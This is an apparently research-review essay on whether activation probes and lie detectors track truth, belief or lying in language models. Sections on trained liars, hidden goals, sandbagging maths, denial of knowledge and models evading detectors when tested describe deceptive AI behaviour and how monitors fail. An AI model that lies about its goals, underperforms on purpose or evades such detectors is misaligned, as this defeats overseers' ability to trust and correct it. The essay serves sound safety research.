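*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses the problem with negation by proposing that models use two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other separates them in a way that reverses when the statement is negated. A classifier that accounted for both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

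In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reproduced the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to statements without "not" had an AUROC of 0.981 on new statements of that kind and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated statements mostly the wrong way round. A general direction, made by combining the directions for both kinds of statement, scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

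Whether a truth probe works on negated statements may depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements but got almost every negated one wrong, classifying true ones as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds.

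Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each of the two directions accounted for. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38%, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing.

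These results suggest that the early reading is about something other than truth. The early layers plausibly register whether the city and country go together, and later layers combine this with "not". The toy network in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* went through comparable stages during training, memorising individual facts within a few steps and only later separating true from false. A researcher could test this sequence in Llama by lowering the reading at layer 7 and again in the middle layers. If the sequence is right, the early change should move the verdicts on plain and negated statements in opposite directions, and the later change should move them in the same direction.

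A probe may also give a wrong reading because the model hasn't worked out the answer yet. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Truth became readable much later for these and for arithmetic than for simple facts. With only two cities, it became readable early again, perhaps because the model could check each city without counting. So if an early probe reads "false" on a correct sum, the model hasn't necessarily made an error. It may not have done the sum yet, in which case, by Harding's criteria, it would lack a representation rather than have a false one. Copying in activations from a later stage of a correctly solved problem wouldn't distinguish these cases very well, but changing the activations behind the early reading would. If the final verdict stays the same, nothing later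 in the model relied on that reading as a verdict.

The model's ignorance can have a similar effect. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a probe that could use all the activations at once:

| Statements | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs about well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many about obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from the obscure set and a set of misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

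Qwen correctly completed only 32% of a sample of prompts from the obscure set. Vicidomini argues that truth is concentrated in one direction when the model knows the facts and more spread out when it doesn't, and that the direction also varies with the kind of fact. A wrong reading from the single direction could therefore mean that the model has a false belief, has no belief, or represents this kind of fact elsewhere. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time and changing the reading changes the answer, a false belief is the most likely of the three. If its answers vary and changing the reading has no effect on them, it probably has no belief.

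Ending each statement with a full stop can affect what these experiments measure. Vicidomini read the activations at the full stop, so the last token was the same in the true and false versions. Without it, the last token was the answer itself, and the single direction did almost as well as the full probe. That result would have suggested that truth occupies one direction in every model, but it partly reflected the difference between the two answer words.

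### False or impossible

Some untrue statements describe something possible, such as "Paris is in Spain", while others describe something impossible, such as a flat shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A feature that responded only to impossible statements might be mistaken for a truth feature if the test contained enough of them.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 4B with 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical examples. Each example had a coherent control, such as a square drawn inside a circle. A probe separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and unresolved puzzles with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers using only the prompt's words or length reached at most 0.54. The model's own answers were much cruder, calling 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including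 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

Lee avoids calling the signal a concept of impossibility. The coherent statements were all controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between controls and the rest. The signal may also reflect only that a statement was strange. None of the four categories covered ordinary falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't show how this signal relates to a truth feature.

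Other work suggests that models make finer distinctions. Lepori (2026) studied how they tell descriptions of reality from hypothetical scenarios and nonsense. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the researchers compared several models' internal states for commonplace, improbable and impossible events, and concluded that the models have a basic understanding of the difference.

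To test whether falsehood and impossibility involve separate features, a researcher could fit one direction to ordinary falsehoods and another to contradictions, then change each in turn. If changing the contradiction direction affects how the model classifies the round square claim but not "Paris is in Spain", that direction does not represent falsehood in general, and its failure to activate on the Paris claim would not be an error.

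### Fifteen personas who deny the facts

Probes can also learn how researchers produced the examples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe that separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations almost perfectly after researchers fine-tuned a model on wrong answers. The paper attributes this to the fine-tuning reorganising the activations around the distinction being trained. The result doesn't show that the model still represented the right answer and suppressed it.

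In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion more broadly by checking whether probes still flag falsehoods when a model plays someone who denies well-known facts. They wrote prompts for 15 such personas, five each from real life, fiction and history, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a medieval physician. The prompts describe each persona but don't dictate its answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses.

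Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief. They sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and kept only the questions it answered correctly. For example, the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing did not take place on a film set, while the conspiracy theorist says it did.

In these conversations, a probe could succeed by recognising the persona's prompt, since every false answer came with one and no true answer did. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the conspiracy theorist had given each of them. They also built three further tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

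- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards a point for each wrong answer to questions such as whether 7 is prime. After many rounds, the wrong answer is the more likely continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The true answer contradicts Nora's view.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]".

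They tried eight earlier probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama. True answers are meant to rank higher, so a score of 0 means that every false answer ranked above every true one.

| What the training examples contrast | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
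| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
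| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes did well when the two answers followed separate prompts, but several of them scored much lower when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. That probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the helpful assistant's prompt, so the drop wasn't only because the model was reading some text it hadn't written.

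The compliance test is the most revealing. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, most of them far below, so they consistently rated the wrong sum in the right brackets as the more honest answer. Occasional arithmetic mistakes can't explain such a consistent reversal, especially since these sums are easy for the models. The probes were mostly detecting something else here, probably compliance.

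The model need not have a feature that means "compliant". A probe is a weighted sum of activations that the researcher chose, and its training may have mixed a truth feature with a compliance feature because the two went together in the examples. In that case, no state of the model misrepresents anything when the probe is wrong. A researcher could separate the components by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction while it chooses among "[13]", "(13)", "[11]" and "(11)". A change in the number would be evidence that the direction affects the model's representation of the sum, and a change in the brackets that it affects compliance. Both might change if the direction is a mixture. Von Klinski and colleagues only read the activations, so their results leave this open.

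### What the new probe tracks

The new probe is trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt might insist on the answer "No" and ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data labels "Yes" as honest, even though that answer disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely. These examples therefore set truth against compliance and likelihood. Leaving out the questions about chemical elements hardly changed the scores, so the gain seems to come from the forced wrong answers rather than the extra subject. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, also raised the oldest truth probe's score from 0.628 to 0.900 with separate prompts.

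When true and false answers shared a persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are less surprising, because the researchers designed its training to remove two of the three confusions. Passing those tests also doesn't guarantee a high score with a shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 with a shared prompt, so it must be sensitive to some property that nobody has identified.

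The new probe did worst on fictional personas. For the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, its score fell to 0.693 on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, which is true in the books but not outside them. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may not fully separate the two sets of facts. If so, some low scores reflect a feature that correctly tracks what is true in the story. A researcher could test this by changing the feature's reading and asking one question about the wizard's world and another about a real stable. If the reading concerns the fiction, only the answer about the wizard's world should change.

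A more basic limit is that the high scores don't show whether the new probe tracks truth or the model's default belief. The two differ only when the model makes an honest error, and the dataset contains no such errors because the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

The brain myth would be a good test for a model that always repeats it. If the probe reads "true", it follows the model's default belief. If it reads "false", the model may contain correct information that the assistant doesn't use, or the probe may have found some other property. In either case, changing the reading would show whether the assistant's answer depends on it.

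The results still bear on whose belief a truth feature shows, because the activations evidently carry information about the assistant's usual answer even while the model plays someone who rejects it. That information may or may not guide the persona's answer. A model playing a flat-earther might reach "the Earth is flat" by reversing what the assistant would say, or by recalling what flat-earthers say. Setting the reading on "the Earth is round" to "false" would change the answer in the first case but not in the second. Only the first case would fit the pattern of a candidate lie, and even then the model may be acting rather than asserting anything.

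### Drift during a conversation

Von Klinski and colleagues used a single question after each persona prompt. In longer conversations, the reading itself can turn around. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They inserted "yes" and "no" as answers to each question and compared the scores φ:

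$$\text{margin} = \sum_{\text{questions}} \big[\varphi(\text{factual answer}) - \varphi(\text{non-factual answer})\big]$$

The margin is positive when the direction favours the factual answers and negative when it favours the others. It was clearly positive at first, but became negative after the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given two examples of reversed answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction had tracked the answer the model should give, which usually matches the factual answer because developers train models to answer factually. This is a better explanation, since the model hadn't lost its knowledge of physics in three exchanges. To find a more robust direction, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues uses forced wrong answers in much the same way.

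Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The truth feature's readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions but inverted on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect on the readings, although the facts are less clear there.

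By the end, the model asserts the claims about chakras and the feature reads "true" on them, so a monitor using this direction would detect no disagreement, and the claims would look like honest error. But when the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it was conscious and the other denying it, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. A model that had really changed its mind wouldn't change it back at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour a role-play explanation, in which the direction follows the position of the current character.

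Mentioning strange claims wasn't enough to cause the change, since the readings hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The drift was also smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in the 4-billion one, so larger models don't seem less prone to it.

These findings are hard to compare directly with the persona results, even though both studies used Gemma 3 27B. The new probe may have found a more stable direction, or a one-line persona prompt may change the model less than a long conversation does. Running the new probe throughout the chakra conversation would help distinguish these explanations. If its output stayed "false", the model would still have its default belief, and the direction that flipped would represent the character's position.

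Lampinen and colleagues took their main readings after an answer was in place, so the activations they read couldn't have caused it. In separate experiments, they pushed the activations along the direction before the model answered. In some conversations, the same push had opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points. The same reversal would occur if the model had started to lie, as in the test for a candidate lie, so it doesn't by itself show that the direction had changed its meaning.

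To distinguish a change of meaning from a change of aim, a researcher would have to measure the reading and its effect at the same point in the conversation. If the reading on a claim about chakras is still "false" just before the model asserts it, and pushing the reading toward "true" makes the model drop the claim, that is consistent with lying. If the reading has already flipped to "true", the researcher could push it back to "false" and ask the model whether a sick friend should replace prescribed medicine with chakra healing. If the model drops the claim and also changes its medical advice, the flipped reading was working like a false belief. If only the claim changes, the reading probably tracked only what the character would say.

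## What lie detectors can show about error and lying

A lie detector learns whatever separates the answers that researchers labelled "lie" from the ones they labelled "honest", so what it detects depends on where the labels come from. It may learn to check facts if the labels come from an encyclopedia, or to detect instructions if they come from the instructions the model received. Labels are direct evidence of lying only if they are based on what the model believed, and those labels are the hardest to get.

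### Labels from facts and labels from instructions

The early truth probes used labels based on whether a statement was true, regardless of whether the model treated it as true. A perfect probe of this kind would flag the brain myth whether the model was lying or mistaken.

To study something closer to dishonesty, later researchers used instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers write the same statement into the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens, so the probe might receive only "The blue whale is the". The text labeled "deceptive" is therefore a fragment that contains no false claim and that the model didn't choose to write.

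Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, but the probes may instead capture the instruction to deceive. A probe trained on the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 on a test where the model's prompt openly told it to lie, and 0.374 on a part of MASK that applies pressure instead. Training on prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697.

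A stricter way to label lies also requires that the model knows the answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, count a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Their probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of such lies but 0.67 on other kinds of lie, and training on more examples often slightly lowered the second figure. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned traces of the instruction to deceive. They never showed the probes the instruction itself, but a model's activations during its reply can still reflect what it read earlier.

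A detector that catches lies a model was instructed to tell can miss those it tells spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. At its working threshold, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies of an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those of a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to the subtlety of spontaneous lies. That may be correct, but a detector that responded to the instruction to lie, rather than to lying itself, would produce the same pattern.

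*The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates the problem in a small game. A model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With an ally, the true number is always the number the model should say, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whichever of the two its designer had in mind. With a rival, the two are opposites, which means that the probe's scores for them must add up to 1:

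$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{true number}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{number to say}} = 1$$

In the final layer of a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to deceive every rival, a probe scored 0.006 for the true number and 0.994 for the number the model should say. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true number perfectly, so the low score doesn't mean the model had stopped representing the truth. Even perfect recovery doesn't establish that the model held a belief, because the prompt states the number and the activations may just contain a copy of it.

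### What a detector of internal conflict lets through

Suppose a detector works exactly as intended and flags a statement only when it conflicts with what the model believes. For a yes-or-no claim, let *t* be the truth, *b* the model's belief and *a* what it asserts. The two kinds of detector then follow different rules:

$$\text{fact checker flags if } a \neq t \qquad \text{conflict detector flags if } a \neq b$$

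When the model's belief is true, *b* equals *t* and the rules are identical. When its belief is false, they always give opposite results, because an assertion that matches the belief must contradict the facts:

| The model believes the brain myth is | It asserts | Fact checker | Conflict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The myth | Flags | Flags a lie |
| False | The truth | Passes | Passes |
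| True | The myth | Flags | Passes an honest error |
| True | The truth | Passes | Flags a lie that happens to be true |

A conflict detector passes a sincere false belief, and improving the detector would make it do so more reliably. People misuse it when they take the absence of a flag as a sign that a claim is true. The same limitation applies to what models report about themselves. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them honestly. If that model denied having those goals, even a perfect lie detector would pass the denial.

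Most tests leave out the last two rows of the table. As in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model normally answers correctly. This filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also gives a perfect fact checker and a perfect lie detector the same score. If a test contained 500 lies, 500 honest truths and 100 honest errors, the fact checker would flag all 100 errors, or 17% of the honest answers, and the lie detector would flag none of them.

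Researchers could include such errors deliberately by giving a model false beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on made-up documents can implant false beliefs even if every document carries a notice that it is false. The notices weakened the beliefs only for the most egregious falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to train one model to believe any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. The more facts the model had trained on, the more deeply it believed new ones. Researchers could have a model like this state the same false sentence both sincerely and as a lie, changing little except what the model believes, and compare the two.

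Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who implant a belief in a model still need to check whether the model holds it. Implanting sometimes fails, especially when the fact is implausible, and the ways to check are the same as for any other belief.

### Verifying a belief

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it asserts, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity. Researchers can only build tests from lies they already have some way of detecting, and those may be easier to catch than the lies they most want to catch. A detector's catch rate on such a test may therefore be too optimistic.

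Evidence for a model's belief can come from its behavior elsewhere, its activations, or its training or prompting. Cooney and colleagues don't consider any of these sufficient by itself. Evidence from activations needs particular care, because if a researcher uses a truth feature to decide which answers are lies, those labels can't then show that the feature detects lies.

Cooney and colleagues get around part of the problem by using models that write out private reasoning before they answer. The reasoning gives evidence of what the model believes, though most detectors have to work without it. The researchers trained 13 model organisms with hidden behaviours from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One behaviour is inventing academic citations about AI safety, and another is deliberately failing maths questions in English but not in other languages. The models discuss the behaviour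 in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded every conversation in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

Because the researchers had trained the models on reasoning of this kind, the models might have been repeating it without holding the beliefs it expressed. The researchers therefore tested whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, such as a French translation that called for a feminine ending. Of the models trained to believe something about the user's gender, the older Qwen relied on that belief in 60% of these cases and the newer one in 78%. The maths models planned to fail on 94% of new problems, including a puzzle disguised as a hedge-fund interview question.

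Many earlier model organisms do less well by this standard. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they seemed to lie about. For example, one model that was supposed to think its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A detector that finds no lie in a model that has only learned a conditioned response may be right.

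Another advantage of the gender models is that a fact checker can't catch their lies, because no reference work records whether the user is male or female. A detector that catches these lies must be responding to something about the model.

### Prompted liars and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first is a judge, another language model that reads the whole conversation, including the model's private reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that introduced it, is trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and reads activations during the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations as the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied. The last detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no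 questions.

The first test of the detectors covered 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Prompts gave the models various reasons to lie about trivia they knew, and half the prompts also told them to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

The 13 trained liars were much harder to catch. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the median scores of the three detectors that use activations or token probabilities:

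| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers retrained the detectors for each model organism, so unfamiliar activations can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is the threshold, which they set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less. The Apollo probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but few of the scores fell on the correct side of the threshold.

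Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the poor results by giving an ordinary Qwen the gender secret in a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again at or near chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its weaker results on the fine-tuned versions seem to come from the fine-tuning, which may have changed what the probe's signal meant or made the signal weaker.

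The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the model's reasoning, and the judge reads that reasoning. Smith and colleagues warn that such labels treat every unspoken deception as honest, so they can't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, the judge scored only 0.53 even for prompted lies.

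Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known result from 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe, had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest answers. Their method scores an answer by averaging its token scores, but their released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across many answers. With the threshold set from whole-answer scores, the share of lies caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

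### Denying knowledge

Liars' Bench is the broadest test of this kind. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains seven sets of lies and honest answers, 72,863 in total, that four open models wrote. Whether an answer counts as a lie depends on the model's default belief. The lies are about the world, the model or its user.

In the hardest set, a user who has stated a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model says it doesn't, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. A reader can't tell from the conversation whether the model is lying, because a model that didn't know the answer would say the same thing.

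Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried five kinds of ordinary probe on this set with a Mistral model. The AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, so the probes consistently rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of the set and tested on the other half reached 0.94 to 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues treat that as an upper bound on what probes can do here, but the result doesn't establish that the model represents its denial as false.

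A detector can do nearly as well by recognising the words "I do not know". For Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues counted denials of knowledge among 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. For a rule that simply flags denials, the AUROC is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{125}{139} + \tfrac{1865}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916$$

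The labels in such sets can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a related set, in which models under similar pressure choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model without the usual safety restrictions disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest answers. The researchers don't know how much this affects published results.

### The same words, true and false

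In a test published in November 2026, Al Zami and colleagues prevented detectors from using differences in wording by including only replies in which Llama had written exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A detector that responded only to the words would score 0.5.

They also needed a direction that didn't depend on the words. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details of real places that no one had recorded. After each question they inserted a denial of knowledge in two phrasings, which gave 240 sets of activations. The knowledge direction is the difference between the averages:

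$$v_{\text{know}} = \bar{h}_{\text{answer known}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answer unknowable}}$$

Both groups contain the same denials, so the replies can't cause the difference. The method doesn't need examples of lies a model has told.

To judge the results, Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. These can do better than 0.5 by luck, because the lies and honest denials answer different questions and so differ in many ways. A direction had to beat the 97.5th percentile of the random ones:

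| Model | Knowledge direction | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction succeeded on Llama and Mistral, barely passed on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The team's main directions, which came from honest and deceptive role-play, scored 0.712 to 0.721 on Llama, no better than a random direction can score by chance. One of them had scored 0.919 on the full set, where differences in wording can help. But a probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.779 on the identical replies, about as well as the knowledge direction.

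The knowledge direction also has problems outside this test. On Llama's full set, its score fell from 0.865 to 0.349 after the researchers removed the part that responded to wording. On a model trained to hide its user's gender, it narrowly passed on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) and failed on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765). The training questions also don't match the test perfectly, because no one could answer the unknowable ones, whereas an honest denial in Liars' Bench concerns a question that has an answer. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows, but don't establish that it does.

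Even if it does, knowing an answer is different from believing that one knows it. A model that has learned to refuse hazardous questions might represent itself as ignorant of the answers. Its denial would then be an honest error, but the knowledge direction would still flag it. Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have, and that whether they are aware of these abilities is an open question. Models can also make the opposite mistake. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, it wrongly confessed on four of them, for instance by agreeing that it had a hidden objective.

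Research on hidden goals comes closer to comparing a lie with a true statement on the same subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that has a hidden goal when it serves enterprise customers but not when it serves free users. The model denies the goal to both groups, so its denial is a lie only to enterprise customers. A probe separated these lies from the model's honest answers to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, it separated the true denials from other honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.745. Presumably, the probe can reach 0.745 from the topic and wording of a denial, and its higher score on the lies depends on the goal. The test covered only one model organism, and the goal may change other things in the network besides making the denial false.

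The comparisons differ in what they can separate:

| What the researcher compares | What a good score can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Truth from falsehood | Whether the model knew |
| The same words after honest and deceptive instructions | One instruction from the other | Whether the model meant to deceive |
| Lies and truths on questions the model gets right | Lies from truths | Whether the detector is checking facts |
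| Identical denials of knowledge | Knowing from not knowing | Whether the model believes that it knows |
| Denials of a goal the model has and of one it lacks | Lies from true denials | What else the goal changes |
| The same falsehood, believed and disbelieved | Lies from honest errors | Whether the implanted belief took hold |

Al Zami and colleagues also measured the share of lies that detectors caught when thresholds were set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each set. On Llama, the best role-play direction caught 47% of lies, the instruction-trained probe 32% and the knowledge direction 21%. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

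### The weak hope and the strong hope

Whether such figures are good enough depends on what the detectors are for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes.

A catch rate of 47% could satisfy the weak hope. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 10 of them are lies. With its threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the detector would catch about 5 of the lies and also flag about 100 honest answers. A reviewer could read these roughly 105 answers instead of all 10,000 and find about half of the lies.

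Indicator semantics is enough when reviewers use a lie detector to flag conversations, because the flag only needs to carry information about lying. It doesn't matter if the flag means "lying or otherwise misbehaving", and a reviewer might even be glad if it also caught honest errors. But the reviewer does have to check that the flag still correlates with lying for the model and conversations under review.

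For the strong hope, Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developers' control. Suppose the model denies having this goal, and the detector passes the denial. Let *p* be the auditor's initial probability that the denial is a lie, *m* the share of lies the detector misses and *f* the share of honest answers it flags. Then:

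$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model's denial is a lie, and a detector that misses 53% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 35%. To get it below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 95% of lies while still flagging only 1% of honest answers. Asking more questions would help if the detector's mistakes were independent, but if it misses one denial because it can't detect this kind of lie, it will probably miss the others too.

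The auditor also needs the miss rate for this model and this lie, which nobody has measured. Test results can't establish it without further assumptions because of the disjunction problem. The results fit equally well whether the detector's signal means "lie" or "lie of the kinds we tested". To justify the strong hope, we therefore need a reason to think the signal means the same thing outside the test.

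To have that reason under a use-based theory, researchers would have to find that the signal represents the particular claim as false in that conversation, that the model uses the signal as it would use a belief, and that the signal could have been wrong. If what a signal represents depends on its history, they would also need to know whether later training had changed the signal's function.

A model's lies may have no common internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare lying to a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece to open a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without representing the idea anywhere, because each one results from a separate search. If a model's lies arise in a similar way, they could form a clear pattern in its behaviour without sharing an internal cause. A probe might then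 catch some kinds of lie and miss others, which would fit the weak hope but not the strong one.

A capable model could also recognise that it is being tested and make its lies easier to detect there than in real use. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team builds lying models, perhaps training them to evade detectors, and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. Training against the detectors would make the test harder and its results more informative. But the first team would still have to prove that its models were lying, so the contest could only include lies that someone knew how to verify.
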